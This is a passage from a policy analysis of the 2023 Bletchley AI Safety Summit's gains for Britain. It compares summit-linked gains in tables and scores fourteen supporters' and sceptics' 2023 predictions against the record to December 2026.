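Individual investments are no easier to connect with the summit. In *Greater Together LA*, a speech to an American audience, the British diplomat Sir Christian Turner cited the American company CoreWeave's $1.5 billion investment in AI computing in Scotland and a Universal theme park in Bedford as examples of business between the two countries. The ordinary reasons for investing in Britain explain both investments.

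### Expertise

The summit gave specialists a good reason to join the Taskforce and gave the team a deadline for its early findings. Mian said officials had worried about attracting the right people and had been "pleasantly surprised" by those who came from universities and companies. He said some of them agreed that the industry should not be assessing its own work. Each roundtable at Bletchley opened with a presentation of the team's research. In one, researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who appeared to be working class. Mian admitted that much of this research had not been peer reviewed.

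But recruitment had begun months before, and the summit also drew on knowledge from the Taskforce. Mian told MPs that officials got to know Bengio through the Taskforce's advisory board. Without that connection, Britain might have had more trouble finding a chair for the scientific report.

The government also had to hire some expertise from outside, both before and after the summit. Faculty's contract ended with the event, and in April 2024 DSIT (2024) agreed to pay the consultancy Capgemini £4.5 million to help AISI find AI specialists over the following year. Hiring this way was sensible for a new team, but contractors take their knowledge with them when they leave.

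Clifford thought, "with a tiny bit of bias", that ten weeks of negotiations had probably produced the best-qualified civil servants in the world on the international side of AI. But he was leaving government that week, and Black, who was on leave from the civil service, was expected to return to a fellowship at Oxford. Mian said the department had not decided who would lead the work next.

Advance knowledge of new models is where the summit made the clearest difference to expertise. Before it, three laboratories had agreed to give access, and officials were still negotiating the detailed terms, which Clifford called "hugely complex" because of commercial secrets and security. At Bletchley nine companies accepted the principle of government testing. (The official statement names ten because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.)

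The agreement was only a principle, and Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". AISI's most important early tests were of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been on the original list of three. The summit usefully made testing look normal across the industry, but the record does not show that it gave Britain access to many models it would not otherwise have seen. In September 2026 Britain learned that Washington could interrupt its access.

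### Whether Washington upstaged the host

Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute on the opening day. Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke at the American embassy instead of the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the result.

Politico's article that day, reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), opened with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss." Harris's aides told Politico that she wanted other countries, including Britain, to use the American approach as a model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) described her announcements as a demonstration of American leadership. Menon called the timing "insensitive", and GZERO Media (2023), a news outlet owned by the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Biden had drawn some attention away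 from Sunak.

British ministers denied that the Americans had upstaged the summit. Sunak told Politico that he thought "actually the opposite" and was pleased that the Americans had chosen that moment. Dowden told Bloomberg (2023) that the two governments were working "hand in glove", and a Downing Street source quoted in LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* was "V pleased" with the "strong cast list". As hosts, they had little choice but to say so. The better evidence for cooperation is that the Americans had told Britain about their institute months earlier, and that Clifford's team spoke to the White House and the Department of Commerce weekly, then daily, before the summit. This also makes it unlikely that Washington was "imitating" Sunak's announcement of the previous week, as Stickings (2023) put it in The National.

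Martin made a more ambitious case for Britain, suggesting that the summit had acted as a "forcing function" on the United States by giving it a deadline for its own policy. Politico's reporting offers some support. Officials said Harris disliked travelling "empty handed" and had pushed for a finished executive order that she could present. But they dated her intervention to June, when the White House had already announced that it would issue an order and Britain had not yet set a date for the summit. The summit may have helped determine the week the order was published, but there is little reason to think that it produced the order or shaped its contents.

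The United States upstaged Britain in publicity and in law, announcing binding rules while Britain had voluntary agreements. Dev Saxena of Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that the White House had published the most detailed set of AI policies any American administration had produced. The two countries' announcements still reinforced each other in substance, since Biden's reporting rules supported Sunak's argument that companies should not be the only judges of their own models. Axios' *The post-UK AI summit world* (2023) described leaders who wanted to act together even as they announced competing measures.

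Politico also reported doubts about how the British and American institutes would work together once America backed its own, since most of the leading companies were American. Those companies were already privately worried about having to deal with a series of national institutes. These concerns mattered more to Britain than which country got the most press coverage that week.

### Diplomatic standing

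For a time the two institutes worked together well. When the two countries signed their agreement on AI safety in April 2024, Raimondo recalled in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* that she had committed at Bletchley to a formal partnership. This is unusually direct evidence of the summit's effect because it comes from the other party to the agreement. The two governments were already talking and might have reached an agreement without Bletchley, but probably later.

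Other governments also used British ideas. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to launch the network of AI safety institutes, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Several of those institutes were founded after Britain's and use its testing software. The scientific report depends even more on Britain, which proposed it, recruited its chair and runs its secretariat. America and Singapore would have set up institutes without Bletchley, but no other government was clearly ready to start the report in 2023.

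British ministers continued to draw on the summit for prestige. HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, a minister's reply in early 2025 to a question raised in a debate on China, cited AISI's links with foreign institutes, the American agreement and the Bletchley Declaration. The minister also said the government was committed to making AISI a statutory body, which would have made it harder for a later government to close. Starmer resigned in June 2026 without having given it that status.

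There is less evidence that other governments consulted Britain more. American officials were in daily contact with Britain before the summit, but they would have needed to talk to any host. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other G7 leader who came. Gill, of the Institute for Government, thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership, and advised it to aim for an influential seat at the table. By 2026 AISI had earned Britain that seat in technical discussions. On the larger decisions, Trump and Xi dealt with each other directly, and Washington restricted foreign access to American models before its allies had any say.

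### Voters

Sunak also hoped the summit would help him politically at home. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, told GZERO Media that the Conservatives had "truly dire polling numbers" and that Sunak needed the summit to project success. Gill doubted voters would notice the summit.

However, Gill was forecasting and had no survey of people's reactions to the summit. The election result is poor evidence either way, because the Conservatives lost heavily in July 2024 but had been far behind before the summit began. Even a poll that found wide awareness of the summit would not show that it had changed anyone's vote.

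### The gains compared

The table rates each gain's link to the summit by whether the gain came afterwards, whether anyone involved attributed it to Bletchley, and how likely it was to have happened anyway.

| Possible gain | Main evidence | Link to the summit | Still held in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory offices in London | OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen London by the end of June 2023 | Very weak | Nothing suggests that either has left |
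| Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Signed in 2025 | Weak to moderate, through AISI | Yes, but voluntary |
| Technology deal with the United States | Signed in 2025, with £150 billion of investment advertised | Very weak | Reportedly on hold since the summer |
| Specialists in government | AISI has over 100 technical staff | Moderate; recruitment began before the summit | Yes |
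| Knowledge of models before release | Nine companies accepted the principle of testing, up from three | Moderate | Partly; Britain has not confirmed access to every leading model |
| Partnership with the American institute | Raimondo traced the 2024 agreement to Bletchley | Strong | Yes, but Washington interrupted access in September |
| Influence on other institutes | The network agreed at Seoul; wide use of British software | Moderate | Yes; Britain coordinates the network |
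| Scientific report | Britain proposed it and runs its secretariat | Strong | Yes, without American support |
| Votes | Gill's forecast that few people would notice | Unknown | No; the Conservatives lost office in 2024 |

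## Predictions made in 2023 checked against the record

Supporters and critics of the Bletchley summit made many predictions about it in 2023, and enough time has passed to check most of them. This section examines 14, seven from supporters and seven from critics. The sources include officials, academics, think tanks, a campaigner, an opposition politician and a journalist.

### Choosing and scoring the predictions

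This section includes only statements that a named person or organisation made between June and December 2023 about the results of the summit or of the policies that surrounded it. It leaves out remarks about the industry in general, such as one that Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Inflection AI, made at a Bletchley press conference. Perrigo reported him saying that the industry might have to consider a pause in training within about five years.

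A statement also had to be a forecast, meaning a claim about the future that events could contradict. Hopes and demands did not qualify, because someone who says governments "should" do something is not wrong if they refuse. Forecasts containing "may" or "unlikely" qualified if there was an outcome to check.

Supporters are people who thought the summit worthwhile on balance, and sceptics are people who thought it inadequate. Some supporters made gloomy predictions.

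Benaich (2023), in *State of AI Report 2023*, published ten forecasts for the following year and later marked each one yes, no or partial. The partial category stops a scorer from "rounding a nearby event into a complete success". This section uses the same three categories and adds a fourth for predictions that are too early to judge.

The selection is not random, and it has several biases:

- Twelve of the 14 authors spoke on or after 2 November, when they already knew most of what the summit had agreed.
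- Three predictions come from one collection of comments by Oxford academics and two from one news article, so some of them overlap.
- None comes from China, Africa or Latin America.
- Vague predictions are hard to score, so the selection favours people who committed themselves to something specific.
- Anyone who writes the tests in 2026 knows the outcomes. Keeping close to the authors' own words reduces this problem but does not remove it.

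### What supporters expected

On 10 July 2023, Garfinkel and Heim reported that several participants in GovAI's workshop thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks on governing AI. The prediction was wrong if China later joined comparable talks.

On 26 October 2023, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted that neither the summit nor the AI Safety Institute would "deliver a new international regulatory framework". A treaty that grew out of Bletchley, or an international body with power over developers, would prove this wrong.

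On 2 November, Rishi Sunak claimed that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". This could come true only if people's ability to control AI grew faster than the danger from it.

On 8 November, Matt Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies would work with governments to test their next models, expected in 2024, before release. The prediction counts as fully correct only if most of the nine did so that year.

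In November 2023, Robert Trager wrote in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that the scientific report could "play a role similar to the IPCC". To do that, the report needs regular editions, support from the main AI powers and some use by lawmakers.

In November 2023, Ciaran Martin wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that he expected the governments of most of the world's population to want a greater say in what risked "looking like an Anglo-American discussion". He thought India, Nigeria or Brazil would have to take a leading part in later meetings.

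In the week after the November summit, Matthew Gill wrote that the high point of British influence in AI "may already have passed". His prediction is fully right only if Britain's influence has since declined in both technical work and diplomacy.

### What sceptics expected

On 2 November, Amba Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, warned government leaders and company executives at Bletchley that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". She was right if a few companies still lead AI and governments depend on them more than they did in 2023.

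On 2 November 2023, Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, promised that a Labour government would urgently require companies to report before training AI models above a certain capability and to run safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023). Treated as a prediction, the pledge fails if Labour won and passed no such law.

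In November 2023, Felipe Thomaz, a marketing professor, told the University of Oxford that governments would require approval before companies could release new products, and that this would "favour the largest companies". His prediction was right if governments imposed such a requirement and it kept newcomers out.

In November 2023, Keegan McBride wrote in the same collection that the Declaration was "unlikely to amount to much". Later agreements or programmes that built on its text would be evidence against his prediction.

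In November 2023, **Martha Bennett**, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said the Declaration "isn't going to have any real impact on how AI is regulated", according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. A law that drew on the Declaration would prove her wrong.

In a November 2023 article, Rory Bathgate expected each country to "continue on its existing trajectory" in AI legislation. His prediction can be tested on Britain, the United States and the EU, whose plans for AI rules were already public.

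In November 2023, the Lowy Institute published "Good optics, less substance", which predicted that Biden's executive order or the EU's legislation would have "more direct regulatory and governance consequences" than Bletchley. If only one of the two did, the prediction was partly right.

### The verdicts

The supporters' seven predictions come first.

| Who | When (2023) | What they expected | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
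|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Heim | 10 July | Perhaps the only chance to include China | China attended the later summits, signed the Paris and New Delhi texts and began an AI dialogue with Washington | Not |
| Chatham House | 26 October | No new international regulatory framework | Every text in the summit series was voluntary | Borne out |
| Sunak | 2 November | The balance tips in favour of humanity | AISI's directors warned that safety techniques had "significant limitations" | Too early |
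| Clifford | 8 November | Nine companies' 2024 models tested before release | AISI tested Anthropic and OpenAI models, but most of the nine had reportedly not given early access by April | Partly |
| Trager | November | A report with a role like the IPCC's | Two full editions, some influence on a Californian law, no American support for the second | Partly |
| Martin | November | Populous countries want a greater say | India hosted the 2026 summit, and more than 80 countries backed its declaration | Borne out |
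| Gill | November | British influence may have peaked | No later British-led text has won both American and Chinese support, but AISI's technical influence has grown | Partly |
| Kak | 2 November | A few companies become more dominant | American and Chinese firms make most of the best models, and Britain relies on voluntary access to them | Borne out |
| Kyle | 2 November | Labour quickly passes binding rules | Labour won in July 2024 and had not introduced a bill | Not |
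| Thomaz | November | Compulsory approval shuts out newcomers | Britain never required approval, and neither did Biden's order | Not |
| McBride | November | The Declaration amounts to little | The scientific report's writers cited it when they chose their scope for 2026; few other effects are visible | Partly |
| Bennett | November | The Declaration does not affect regulation | No known law draws on it | Borne out |
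| Bathgate | November | Countries keep to their own paths on legislation | Britain and the EU did, but Trump revoked Biden's order | Partly |
| Lowy Institute | November | The American order or the EU's law matters more | The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025; the order was revoked | Partly |

| Camp | Borne out | Partly | Not | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
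| Supporters | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sceptics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The two camps did about equally well, and with seven predictions each, a difference of one is not meaningful. Gill is the hardest to place, because he called the summit a success but doubted that Britain could lead for long. Moving him to the sceptics would not change the result.

Only four of the 13 predictions that can be judged were fully right. TIME (2023) reported that five of the nine predictions in the previous year's *State of AI* report had come true. Those predictions covered subjects such as investment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that informed people forecast the politics of AI no better than its business.

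The accuracy of a prediction depended more on its type than on the forecaster's camp. Chatham House, McBride, Bennett and Bathgate all expected the summit to change little, and none of them was plainly wrong. The three failed predictions all came from people who expected something definite to happen. "Little will change" is usually a safe forecast about a non-binding agreement. Benaich's similar forecast for 2024, that global AI governance would make limited progress, was broadly right but not much use to a government deciding what to do next.

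### Comparing Bletchley with Biden's order

Most of the sceptics compared the summit with laws and orders elsewhere. McBride thought the American executive order had undercut Britain, and Bennett thought it had more substance than the Declaration. Kyle said the Americans and Europeans were "moving ahead with real safeguards".

People who expected Biden's executive order to matter more than the Bletchley Declaration had good reason in November 2023, because only the order had legal force. But they did not allow for how easily another president could revoke it, and it lasted less than 15 months. Britain's AISI, which had no legal powers, had more staff in 2026 than ever before and had just received more money.

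The Lowy contributor was right about the EU's legislation but wrong about the American executive order. Because the article named the order "or" the legislation, a generous scorer could call the prediction fully correct. The EU's law lasted because its institutions had spent three years agreeing on it and could not undo it with one signature. The forecasters were writing only a year before an American presidential election, and they could have treated the order as less certain than the EU's law.

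Bennett's prediction held for a narrower reason. The Declaration has had no visible effect on regulation, but the summit probably has, through the scientific report it commissioned. Californian legislators drew on that report for the incident rules in SB 53. Nobody in the sample predicted that the summit would influence law in this way.

Trager came closest when he suggested that the report could become the summit's equivalent of the IPCC. He said it would need to produce findings faster than the IPCC does, and Bengio's team managed this and also published updates between editions. Trager was too hopeful about the report's authority, because it does not need government approval and the United States declined to support the 2026 edition.

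### Testing before release

Clifford's forecast is the one whose verdict depends most on when someone checks it:

- **April 2024:** it looked wrong, because only Google DeepMind had reportedly given AISI anything close to early access.
- **December 2024:** it was partly right, after tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **June 2026:** ministers were claiming that AISI had worked with every frontier company before deployment, so the forecast had arguably come true about 18 months late.
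- **September 2026:** Washington had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them.

Clifford had described the obstacle that caused the first delay. He told MPs that OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious competitor when it finished the model. He expected "very large" commercial pressure to release the next version early. He thought the Bletchley agreement would help governments resist that pressure, but it contained no deadline or procedure.

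Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked in *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit* whether participants would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" to AI safety. Forty-three people made forecasts, and the site settled the question as "No". That judgment is harsh on the companies' safety policies but fair on the testing agreement, which became practical only when governments and individual companies later worked out the details.

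Clifford was more accurate about China. He thought China was unlikely ever to join the Western testing regime, although the two sides' standards might grow closer. Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's home markets, he said, so testing was partly a question of jurisdiction. Three years later China was still outside the regime, and the American treasury secretary was talking about exchanging best testing practices with Beijing. Liz Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word remains untested, because China has signed nothing demanding.

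### Whether British influence peaked

Gill assessed the summit twice, once before it and once after. A week before the summit, Gill (2023) wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* that Sunak could say his gamble had paid off if, in three years, Britain was leading an international network and secretariat modelled on the IPCC and these were "setting the global agenda".

The three years ended in the autumn of 2026. By then Britain coordinated the network of national AI institutes and hosted the secretariat that runs the scientific report, mainly at AISI. But it was not setting the global agenda. The United Nations had its own scientific panel, the United States had stopped backing the report, and Trump and Xi were arranging AI talks. Britain met most of Gill's test as he worded it, but not the part that mattered most to Sunak's ambition.

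After the summit Gill was more pessimistic. He argued that other countries were quickly taking over from Britain, that most leading AI firms were American, and that Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included both America and China. These reasons have held up well. At the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, China did not sign the ministers' statement. The firms being American mattered even more than Gill suggested, because in 2026 it allowed Washington to decide when British testers could see a new model.

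Gill's prediction that Britain's influence had peaked was only partly right, because it was mainly about diplomacy. In November 2023 AISI had only just launched and had published no evaluations. By 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, and other countries' institutes were using its software. On the summit's last day, a DSIT official told reporters that the institute would "act as a global hub on AI safety", according to LBC, and this has largely come true among government testers. Burnham's G20 presidency could also give Britain a new diplomatic high point in November 2027, which would prove Gill wrong.

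### The law that both parties expected

Kyle made the most specific pledge in the sample, and it is the clearest failure. He named the duties he wanted, and his party won a majority large enough to pass them. He then spent more than a year as technology secretary, the minister who would have introduced the bill.

Sunak had conceded at his closing press conference that "binding" rules would probably be needed, though he wanted to move faster than legislation allowed. The government and the opposition therefore both expected binding rules, but neither had introduced a bill by December 2026. Sunak held back because he wanted to understand the technology first, while Labour widened its planned bill to include harder subjects and came to prioritise growth. Kyle could promise urgency in opposition because he did not yet have to weigh the bill against relations with Washington or investment by the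 companies it would regulate.

Kyle's failure does not count in the supporters' favour, because he had also said that other governments were leaving Sunak behind, and his own government's inaction left Britain further behind the EU.

### China's later chances

Garfinkel and Heim were reporting the views of workshop participants, whose reasoning was sound in July 2023. The OECD and the G7 excluded China, and the participants doubted that the United Nations could make progress. They did not foresee that other hosts would keep including China in the summit series, or that an American president would open direct talks.

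Part of the argument still holds. Participants expected Chinese policy to become harder to influence soon, and China's work on its own World AI Cooperation Organization fits that. But Britain did invite China in 2023, so nobody can know how China would have behaved if excluded.

### Hopes and demands

Some of the best-known statements of 2023 were not forecasts, although people now quote them as if they were. Garfinkel and Heim listed six kinds of outcome that their workshop thought valuable:

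| What the workshop wanted | What followed |
|---|---|
| A shared statement by governments | The Declaration, in softened language |
| The beginnings of new international institutions | National institutes and a network between them, but no international body |
| Wider use of British policy ideas | Testing spread to other countries; a licensing regime never began, even in Britain |
| Commitments from laboratories | Thresholds for severe risk at Seoul, but no agreed minimum share of resources for safety |
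| More awareness of AI risks | Probably, though the summit's share is impossible to measure |
| Annual summits | Roughly annual meetings, with less and less about safety |

In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and other GovAI researchers later called Bletchley "largely a success". That is reasonable judged against their own list, because something followed under every heading, even if the most ambitious versions did not.

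People who wanted enforcement got much less. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience hoped that the summit would begin to move discussion towards enforcement. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted the meetings in South Korea and France to seek a consensus on international regulation, including which standards had to be international. Neither meeting produced one. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, set the strictest condition. She told the University of Oxford that the summit would succeed if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, and fail if it left only photographs, good wishes and a vague declaration. By that standard it has failed so far, though she did not set a deadline.

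### What nobody in the sample foresaw

Clifford expected companies to come under commercial pressure to release models early. Nobody considered that the companies might be willing to cooperate with testing and that their own government might stop them. In 2023 the United States was Britain's closest partner on testing, so listing it among the risks would have seemed strange.

None of the authors anticipated how far American policy would turn either. Washington refused to sign the closing statement of a later summit and dropped its support for the scientific report. Nor did the authors expect Britain to take "safety" out of its institute's name. Clifford told MPs that the next two summits would be "checkpoints" on the promises made at Bletchley. Seoul partly served that purpose, but the French hosts did not schedule a session to examine the companies' frameworks.

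The largest omission from the predictions was an AI accident like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a possibility the government's own discussion paper had raised. The people predicting the summit's consequences wrote about declarations, laws and the rivalry between governments, but did not ask what would happen to voluntary arrangements after a serious accident. Britain's ministers had not settled that question by December 2026.
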